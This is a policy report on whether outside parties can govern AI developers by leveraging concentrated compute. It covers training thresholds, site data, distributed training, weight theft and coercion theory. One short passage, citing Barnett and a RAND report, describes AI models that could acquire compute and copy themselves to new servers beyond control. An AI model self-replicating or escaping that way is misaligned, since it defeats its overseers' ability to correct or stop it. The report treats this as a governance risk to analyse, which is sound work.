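# Can outsiders govern AI developers whose computing power sits in a few places?

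## The parties, the sites and what counts as outside constraint

Companies build the most capable AI models on specialized chips, tens of thousands at a time, in very large data centers. Compute, the processing power those chips supply, is physical, expensive and stays where it is installed. Governments therefore use it to try to control the technology. They subsidize it at home, refuse to sell it to rivals and base reporting rules on it. Many plans for regulating AI development assume a government with authority over the territory where the data centers are located. Many parties with reason to worry about a developer lack that authority. A rival power, a country that sells essential machinery, a group of treaty members or a foreign regulator may want the developer to go slower, drop a project or work differently, but none of them can send officials into the data centers. In this report,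 such parties are outsiders, and outside constraint is whatever they can do to influence the developer without authority over the site.

### What a frontier developer needs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people needed for all three. Data and algorithms spread easily. A published training method can't be withdrawn, and researchers who change employers take a good deal of knowledge with them. Compute has to be housed in a building that can cost several billion dollars, and the owner needs permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chips now commonly used as a unit for measuring compute, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

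The developer often does not own the computing power it uses. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market for rented AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and most large developers either belonged to one of the three or had a partnership with one. Outside constraint targets the developer or the host state, meaning the state where the main sites are, and can sometimes reach either through the company that owns the chips.

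Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who holds the file can copy it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Pressure on a site is therefore most effective before the weights exist, because afterwards a copy may be anywhere.

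### Training, inference and FLOP

Training creates a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or do a job. The difference that matters most for control is the number of chips each needs. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a copy of it then runs on a few. But these models have so many users that most AI compute goes to inference, as Sastry and colleagues report, so a data center full of busy chips doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that inference clusters constantly exchange internet traffic with customers, while training clusters typically read data stored on the premises, a difference that a data center's operator can see.

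The distinction is less clear than it used to be. "Reasoning" models get better answers by running for longer. Barnett worries more about models that can do AI research, since they could bring about rapid progress through inference alone.

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a fair working assumption is 40% of peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The length of a run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips and 4 × 10¹⁴.

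| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | about 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

H100-equivalents express an amount of compute as the number of H100 chips that would supply it, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The three run sizes come from actual or proposed rules. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supplies the two lower figures. Its draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP, prohibit training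 above 10²⁴, and allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks but would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

A FLOP count measures how much computation a model used, though, not how dangerous the model is. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slow end, a capability that would take the sixteen chips five years to reach with today's algorithms would take them twenty months with next year's.

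### What counts as being outside

An outsider lacks permanent local presence, meaning people or authority continuously at the site. Resident inspectors, a local regulator entitled to walk in and, at the extreme, an occupying army all count as presence. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give its coalition presence among its own members, because inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. The legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined for the United States on November 30, 2026 would also create presence, because it would put independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

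Short inspection visits are a borderline case of outside constraint, but an inspector who leaves after each visit is best counted as an outsider who has negotiated access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That gap is serious because a cluster of 100,000 H100s finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a developer could begin and end it between two quarterly visits. Negotiations for access can also fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence.

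Devices left at a site are harder to classify. A monitor on the network cables, or a limit that the manufacturer built into the chip, can work for an outsider who has nobody there, though someone at the site may tamper with it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such equipment could make rules about data-center computation verifiable within a few years, assuming all the hardware undergoes mutual inspection and then continuous monitoring. The device still depends on an outsider's presence if that monitoring requires a permanent guard, but not if occasional checks of randomly chosen racks are enough. Whether outsiders must be present therefore depends on the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise find that physical access can often substitute for missing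 technical tools.

An outsider may also act with the consent of the party it constrains. Harack and colleagues separate two kinds of verification, and an outsider may use both. Unilateral verification establishes by satellite or espionage whether a state is complying. In cooperative verification, the state helps to prove its own compliance.

### Four kinds of outsider

A rival state has the strongest motive to constrain an AI developer but the least access to it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the best-known version of the rival's reasoning, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a competitor alone builds a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategic domain, and so will stop it by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centers and power supplies. The target has reason to distrust any demand from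 a rival, since complying would leave it weaker against that rival.

A supplier state controls something the site cannot do without. The United States has acted as one toward China since October 2022, when it prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI. A supplier state also has commercial interests. Brookings, the Washington research institute, notes that in 2025 the US government required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the requirement. China is a supplier too, and it responded to the American controls by limiting exports of raw materials for chipmaking.

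A treaty coalition is an outsider only to states that have not joined it or will not let it in. Scher and colleagues want one led by the United States and China, which they think could bring in or suppress everyone else. Some safety advocates place their hopes in middle powers instead. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the idea that such countries can substantially influence American and Chinese frontier developers "untenable in the world as it is today". That is plausible if they rely on persuasion, but a middle power that is the only maker of a part is also a supplier state, and its influence then depends on that part.

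A regulator has leverage over a developer's revenue when the developer sells in its market. The European Union, with its AI Act of 2024, is the usual example. Conditions of sale have far-reaching effects when the market is large, but they least affect a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

One government can fill several of these roles. The United States is the host state for its own laboratories, and it is both a rival and a supplier to China's.

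### The host state in between

Outside pressure usually reaches a firm through its host state, which has the police, the courts and the legal power to enter premises. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that works this way. An international organization would certify states rather than companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions chips. Domestic regulators would deal with the firms, which would expose fewer of the firms' secrets to foreign officials and could allow a quick response to violations.

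*Triadic Coercion* (English, 2019) reviews a book by Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili about states that threaten or strike another state to make it act against an armed group on its soil. This is a violent counterpart to the three-party arrangement described here, and it has the same weakness, since success depends on what the state in the middle is able and willing to do.

A host government can act quickly against its developers when it is willing. Access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on June 12, 2026 because of restrictions under US export controls and resumed on July 1, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But outsiders can do little if the host is unwilling. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up voluntary sharing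 of models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out reading it as mandatory licensing. A government that won't require licenses for its own reasons is unlikely to require them because outsiders ask.

Koonin doubts that even a willing host has much leverage over an AI laboratory. Bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate, distribute its work or publish its models. Staff and weights can move in this way, but a campus with its own power allocation and several billion dollars of equipment is much harder to move, so the host has the most leverage there.

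### Slowing, stopping and directing

Delaying a developer is easiest for an outsider. It doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing, because fewer chips, or later ones, will have some effect anyway. Stopping one activity, such as training above a FLOP limit, is harder because the outsider has to tell forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines. Stopping everything is simpler to check. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Directing how work is done is harder still, because an outsider that wants a developer to use particular safety techniques has to see into the work, judge its quality, and keep judging it as the methods change.

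Barnett would dispute this ranking, since *The Closing Window* argues that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. The disagreement is mostly about how much assurance is needed. Barnett is considering states that each want firm evidence of the other's restraint, and they would need about as much monitoring to verify a slowdown as to verify a halt. A supplier that withholds chips can cause delay without such evidence, and needs monitoring only to learn how much delay it caused.

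Amodei's outline for a bill shows what a host state can attempt with people on the inside. It covers all three aims with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, government authority to block models judged unsafe, and mandatory risk assessments before training.

### Why compute became the handle

Much of this thinking starts from Sastry and colleagues' February 2024 claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. The sites are large and use a lot of power, so others can find them. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it. Engineers can count chips and measure their speed. Data, algorithms and finished models don't have these properties to the same degree.

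Detectability, excludability and quantifiability are all less useful to an outsider than to a host state, though to different degrees. Whoever possesses the chips can exclude others from using them, and after delivery that is the target's side, so an outsider can mostly deny access only before delivery. Measuring the FLOP of a particular run is harder than counting the chips in a building, because it requires records that the operator keeps. Distance weakens detectability least, but Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might conceal a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding one does not reveal which models run there.

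Koonin denies that outsiders can even detect AI development, arguing that an AI program has no unique observable footprint and that a 70-billion-parameter model training on a rented cluster looks just like a weather forecast. Koonin is right that outsiders can't identify the workload. But a model of that size is modest by frontier standards, and a site that draws tens of megawatts is hard to overlook whatever its owner computes there. Outsiders can therefore detect capacity, though Sastry and colleagues add that spreading training across many data centers would make even capacity harder to detect.

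## Concentration: what it means and what could end it

Finding the large sites helps an outsider only if what it worries about stays inside them. The word "concentration" covers four separate facts about AI. A few sites hold much of the compute, a few firms make the parts that every site needs, a few companies own the chips, and a few developers have the capability to produce and run the most advanced models. All four are true to some degree at present, but any one could become less true while the others hold, and each is useful to an outsider in a different way.

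### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI sites in late November 2026. The five with the most compute are all in the United States.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Memphis) | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
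| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The five sites together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total is less certain because that total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to around 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025 and projects that the stock will roughly triple during 2026. On those numbers, the five sites hold about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 2 alone holds about 3%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share of the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 at 44%, so an outsider that monitored all of them would still miss more than half.

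Figures for single sites go out of date within months. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts New Carlisle, the main campus of Amazon's Project Rainier, at about 471,000 H100-equivalents and 751 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the same 471,000 for the winter of 2025–26 but 626 megawatts for the computing equipment, so the higher power figure probably includes cooling and other overhead. The campus had grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents by October. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon spread Project Rainier over three states, so outsiders can't infer how many sites to look for from a company's announcement of one "cluster".

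China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, between 5 and 6% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### Suppliers, owners and users

The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than the sites that house them. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory and lithography machines those factories need. Even if buyers spread their chips over thousands of small sites, the chips would still come from the same factories. A developer can reduce its dependence on any one chip designer, as Anthropic has done by training and serving Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Willison (2026). Replacing the factories takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much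 usable memory as its entire domestic supply, its output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even so, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest served smaller developers, openly released models, recommendation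 systems and other uses.

The owner and users of a data center can be different companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a competing developer that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of the newer campus. Pressure on the owner of a shared site affects all its tenants, and an outsider that objects to only one of them needs the owner to treat that tenant differently.

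### Why few, fixed sites favor an outsider

Concentration makes AI development easier to monitor, and it makes agreement easier because fewer governments are needed. Barnett thinks a restraint regime could rest on a deal between the United States and China, partly because AI development is concentrated in those two countries. If more countries hosted AI development, more governments would have to agree, and developers would have more places to move.

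Pressure on a site can have a lasting effect because the site takes a long time to replace. At New Carlisle, workers began clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were operating by June 2025, about 16 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the next large extension will take 22 months from the first foundations. The campus has cost an estimated $39 billion so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a developer that lost 16 months would face a record nearly five times higher.

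A developer can shorten that delay by renting. The leading developers use less than half of all AI compute, so a developer willing to outbid other users can find capacity elsewhere. Renting is expensive, though, and Epoch reported in May 2026 that the price of chip time had already risen by about 30% that year. There may also be less to rent in future. In Epoch's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, they would hold about 80% within five years. They would then have fewer places to rent from if they lost a site.

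An outsider gains less from concentration when all the large sites are in one powerful country. The outsider then has only one government to persuade, but that government can block outside governance of nearly all frontier AI development. Because the sites are in fixed locations, they are also vulnerable to attack.

Measuring concentration as a share can also mislead. Barnett points out that most chips may remain easy to track while the number of untracked ones grows large enough for a major training run. If the world has 48 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, one percent is 480,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six days.

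### Training across many sites

Large training runs have needed a single site because their chips have to exchange data constantly. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through its part of the data and calculates a correction to the model's weights. The groups then combine their corrections before starting the next step. A step may last seconds, but sending a terabyte, roughly the weights of a large open model, over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. Separate sites linked this way would spend nearly all their time waiting.

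With low-communication methods, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps alone. The clusters then exchange only the accumulated change, merge the results and continue training. If they do this a few times a day, the 13 minutes hardly matter. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Barnett, citing Kryś and colleagues (2025), warns that such advances could let large runs continue on small, untracked clusters. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research that would help make this possible. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2026), one of Barnett's examples, deals with making distributed pretraining resilient.

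How much distributed training weakens an outsider depends on who does it and why. A developer may link several large campuses because no single site can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* predicted this in 2025 and cited Google's Gemini 1.0 as a precedent. The outsider then has more sites to watch, but each is still conspicuous. Someone evading a rule would instead link many clusters that are each too small to attract notice. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave 16-chip groups unmonitored, and one such group would need five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If linking groups did not slow them down, sixty could reach it in a month, and six thousand could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

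Linking clusters has some drawbacks in practice, and Epoch describes training across several campuses as uncommon, with demonstrations only below frontier scale. Barnett lists several countermeasures. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, because a cluster that can't hold the model can't easily take part in training. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or use their intelligence agencies. But a lower size limit would mean tracking many more owners, and a capable adversary might disguise its traffic. Most of these measures also need the host state's cooperation, so an outsider would depend mainly on its own intelligence agencies.

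### Less compute for the same capability

Better algorithms are a greater threat to concentration, because they let developers reach a given capability with a smaller site. Epoch AI uses trends in model capabilities and records of training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. The estimates that Barnett cites vary too widely to settle on a single rate of algorithmic progress.

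In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used much less, according to a summary of his post on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user fairly cautioned that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

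Kaplan argued against a proposal to limit AI progress by capping pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss as its older GPT-4o, but o1 scored 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Reinforcement learning can therefore add much capability without a larger pretraining run. It also suits scattered hardware better than pretraining does, because much of the work is generating attempts, which separate clusters can do with little traffic between them.

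None of this means that frontier developers can do without their sites. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A fleet of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days. The final training run takes up a small part of the chips' work. They also serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Kaplan's figure weakens the case for rules based on the size of a training run much more than it weakens the case that a leading developer needs a very large fleet.

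The move toward smaller runs may also be partly temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor because companies had too few chips for another large increase and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Larger sites have since eased the chip shortage.

Regulators can respond by lowering their thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular revisions by an expert panel, which would tighten the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A lower threshold can be reached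 at smaller sites. A 90-day training run needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 3,200 to reach 10²⁵. Many more buildings can house 3,200 chips, so the world's computing power looks much less concentrated at the lower threshold.

### A worked example: 750 chips

A cluster of 750 H100s would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling, less than a thousandth of what Colossus 2's equipment draws. At 40% of peak speed, it would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take about 10.6 years to perform 10²⁶. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by *g* every year, a run on the same cluster that begins after *n* years would reach the same capability in 10.6 / *g*ⁿ years.

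| Start of the run | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.6 years | 10.6 years |
| After 1 year | 3.5 years | 21 months |
| After 2 years | 14 months | 107 days |
| After 3 years | about 5 months | 18 days |

The owner of the cluster doesn't have to wait three years. A later run would overtake one started immediately, but waiting too long also delays the result. The earliest finish comes from starting when the run would take 1 / ln *g* years. At sixfold, that means waiting about 20 months, training for seven and finishing after 2.2 years. At threefold, the owner waits 27 months, trains for 11 and finishes after 3.1 years. A cluster limit that seems to delay the result by a decade therefore delays it by two or three years.

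The example leaves out a lot, most obviously that the leading developers would improve too. If the record for a single site continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, the largest site would have 36 times today's compute after three years, and its owner would also have better algorithms. A developer with the 750 chips would have matched the models of 2026, but the leading developers would be far ahead. Growth on that scale is uncertain. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, though it then expects a return to the trend. Epoch also finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

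Whether a moving frontier reassures an outsider depends on what the outsider fears. A rival state that mainly wants not to fall behind can tolerate a small cluster whose models are always three years behind. But if an outsider fears a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, a small cluster that reaches it is still dangerous, even if better models exist elsewhere and might help with defense.

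Several other omissions in the example make control look harder than it is. The example counts only the one successful run, not the experiments that precede it. It also assumes that the cluster's owner learns every improvement, but companies keep some of their best methods secret. Large sites help produce these improvements, so an outsider that slowed those sites would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

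Training could also take less time than calculated. The calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic, where it works, could roughly halve the times. And 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high a starting point after Kaplan's disclosure. If 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a worrying model, the 750 chips would need only 13 months with today's algorithms, or about two months if they start a year from now and algorithms improve at the sixfold rate.

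### Running longer and copying the weights

Models that perform better when they run longer weaken rules about training, but their capabilities may still depend on large sites. Barnett observes that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of compute, only large clusters can do it, and a restraint regime would already be monitoring those. Running many copies at once also takes large clusters. A thief with sixteen chips can use a stolen model for only a few tasks at a time, while the developer can run enough copies to serve millions of customers or do research in parallel.

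The clearest case of capability leaving a site is someone copying a model's weights. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size could fit in a cluster that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can transfer part of a capability without copying the weights.

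Recovering a copied model is close to hopeless. Barnett explains that ordinary training places many copies of the weights on different chips and saves more along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behavior, which would be much easier for the developer than for an external thief. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it, because verifying deletion is an unsolved problem. The authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further when only a small group has received them, but after a public release, thousands of people may have downloaded them.

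Barnett also considers models that could obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers. A RAND report that the paper cites explores responses as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and Barnett doubts that even these would be enough.

Concentrated sites therefore give outsiders some control over the next model but very little over those already trained. A copied model loses relative value as better ones appear, and whoever holds it still needs a large fleet of chips to build a competitive successor. This helps protect against a rival's long-term lead, but not if the copied model is already dangerous or can do AI research well enough to find the efficiency gains a small cluster needs to compete.

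### Which changes can governments reverse?

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
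| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that acts autonomously |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Knowledge and files get the worst ratings. They can spread without anyone moving a machine, and nobody can make researchers forget a training method. Chips are somewhat easier to bring back under control, at least in principle, because a government can find and collect them. Three of the four reversible changes are political. For example, a state that refuses inspectors this year may accept them after a frightening incident.

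The ratings are judgments, and some are open to question. Barnett considers distributed training less permanent than other algorithmic progress, though both are published techniques. This makes sense only if countermeasures such as memory limits work. In the table, Barnett also rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but the paper's text says widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible."

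The changes also reinforce one another. Untracked hardware matters more when training can be distributed, and better algorithms make every untracked chip more useful. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognize the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many missing chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends acting early, with measures that preserve concentration at modest cost. Governments would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent instead, which would keep the hardware in large data centers that are easy to track.

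That policy would make the sites easier to watch, but it would not help all outsiders equally. Renting from the large cloud companies increases the share of compute that a few mostly American owners control. This would give the US government more leverage over foreign developers that rent from those companies. A country worried about American developers would have fewer sites to monitor, but it would depend even more on what the US government was willing to do.

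## Leverage: when a threat or a refusal changes conduct

Leverage is the ability to change a target's conduct by giving, withholding or inflicting something. An outsider that can find a developer's sites, or that sells the parts those sites need, may still be unable to change what the developer does. Most of the theory of leverage comes from the study of war and sanctions, and much of it goes back to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling.

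### Force, threats and supply

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force only has to overcome an opponent's strength, whereas coercion uses what the opponent wants and fears to change what it does. The victim has to know what the coercer wants, and expect to be hurt for refusing and spared for complying. A bargain must also be possible, because a victim that would lose more by complying than by refusing has no reason to comply.

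Strategists make a related distinction between denial, which makes the unwanted act fail, and punishment, which leaves the actor worse off for having done it. A supplier that refuses to sell chips is practicing denial, because a developer with fewer chips trains less, whatever its managers think of the refusal. A threat works only if the target decides to give way. Withholding chips therefore requires less knowledge of the target and less trust, but it also achieves less. Schelling points out that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, and the same is true of a shortage. A shortage of chips can't make a developer adopt a particular safety technique, so an outsider who wants that needs a threat or an offer.

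A supplier can withhold chips to weaken a buyer or to change its behavior, but to some extent it has to choose between the two. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Schelling recounts in *The Art of Commitment* that President Truman told de Gaulle the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended on those supplies, and it withdrew. The threat gave the French no one to fight, and they could end the pressure by leaving. An embargo that the supplier means to keep up whatever the buyer does may weaken the buyer, but it gives the buyer no reason to behave differently.

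### Preventing an act and reversing one

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence uses one to bring about an act or stop one already under way. Someone who deters can set up the threat and wait, but someone who compels usually has to start doing something unpleasant and keep doing it until the other side complies. The coercer therefore has to be able to withstand any harm the pressure does to itself for that long. Schelling thinks compellence also needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The coercer also has to specify how much is enough, because an instruction like "go back" doesn't say how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear.

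A warning not to begin a training run above some number of FLOP is a deterrent threat. Once the run is under way, a demand to end it is much closer to compellence, because the developer has to change course in public and write off what it has spent. Getting a developer to "slow down" is harder still, because it is not obvious what counts as compliance or when the demand ends. A limit on training would also have to last for years. For demands of that sort, Schelling advises holding a pledge or a hostage, or using pressure that the coercer can resume.

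Small violations can erode even a clear limit. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands, then wades. A developer could likewise exceed a limit a little at a time, without any single violation seeming worth a crisis. A numerical limit makes this easier to notice, but better algorithms can still change what a given number allows.

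Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects that deterring a state from developing a superintelligent system will be harder than deterring it from using AI in a specific way. An outsider can't describe the forbidden system precisely and has no reliable sign that a rival is close to building it. Superintelligence may also look so valuable to the rival that no penalty outweighs it. Lonergan still sees some promise in threats to the energy, facilities and chips that development needs.

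### A condition for compliance

Schelling's requirement that the target do better by complying can be written as an inequality. Let G be what the target gains by defying the outsider instead of complying. The outsider detects defiance with probability *d* and, if it does, carries out its threat with probability *e*. The target loses L if the threat is carried out. If the target complies, the outsider still inflicts the same loss with probability *a*.

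Defiance is then worth G − (*d* × *e* × L) on average, and compliance is worth −(*a* × L). The target complies when

G < (*d* × *e* − *a*) × L

With *d* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and L = 100, the right-hand side is (0.4 − 0.1) × 100 = 30, so the threat outweighs gains of up to 30. The table changes one probability at a time and keeps L at 100.

| Case | *d* | *e* | *a* | Threat outweighs gains up to |
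|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Poor detection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Certain detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Weaker resolve | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Complete assurance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Little assurance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 5 |

When detection is poor, the chance of catching a violation falls by a little over 60%, but the threshold falls by more than 80%, because the risk of suffering despite complying does not change. Assurance is the target's confidence that the outsider will spare it if it complies. Making that confidence complete would help exactly as much here as making detection perfect. If *a* is as large as *d* × *e*, no penalty works, however severe. A permanent embargo is the extreme case, with *a* equal to 1.

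### Where the condition breaks down

All these quantities are the target's beliefs. An outsider with excellent satellites gets no benefit from them if the developer thinks it can hide. The probabilities also affect one another, because an outsider that acts on weaker evidence will catch more violations but also punish more innocent parties. If that raises *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 and *a* from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold drops from 30 to 25.

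The inequality treats the target as a single party, but a developer may receive the gain while its host state suffers the loss, as when an outsider threatens the country's trade. The threat then works only if the host is willing to comply and can make the developer comply. The host may instead receive the gain while the developer loses revenue, and a company facing that loss may be more flexible than a government concerned about its pride.

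G should include pride and precedent, which an outsider can easily forget. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects reasons scholars expect states to resist compellence. Giving in may invite further demands, and it is humiliating. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, which simple averages of gains and losses don't capture.

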